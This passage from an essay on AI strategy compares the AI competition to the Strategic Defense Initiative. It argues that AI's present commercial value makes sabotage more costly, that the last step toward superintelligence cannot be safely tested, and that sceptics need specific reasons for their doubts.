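AI is also useful at every stage of its development. SDI's large lasers and battle stations had almost no civilian customers, so Congress could cut their budget without much harm to the economy. Companies earn money from today's AI and spend it on developing the next generation. A state that attacked a data centre to stop a future superintelligence would also be attacking services that people and businesses rely on now. AI's present usefulness therefore makes sabotage more damaging and makes the competition less likely to fade as SDI did.

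Public tests still leave the most important beliefs unsettled because they measure existing systems. They do not show whether a recursion would lead to superintelligence or how great an advantage it would bring. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can run repeated large tests of the later stages without risking disaster. Parnas had a similar objection to SDI's software. In both cases nobody can safely test the last step, so good results at earlier stages cannot fully settle the argument.

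The failure of SDI's beam weapons is no evidence that AI sceptics are right. Those who doubted the lasers could point to specific shortfalls in power and beam quality, and to an opponent who would keep changing the target. Those who doubt superintelligence need similarly specific reasons about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a case in which a sceptic was wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
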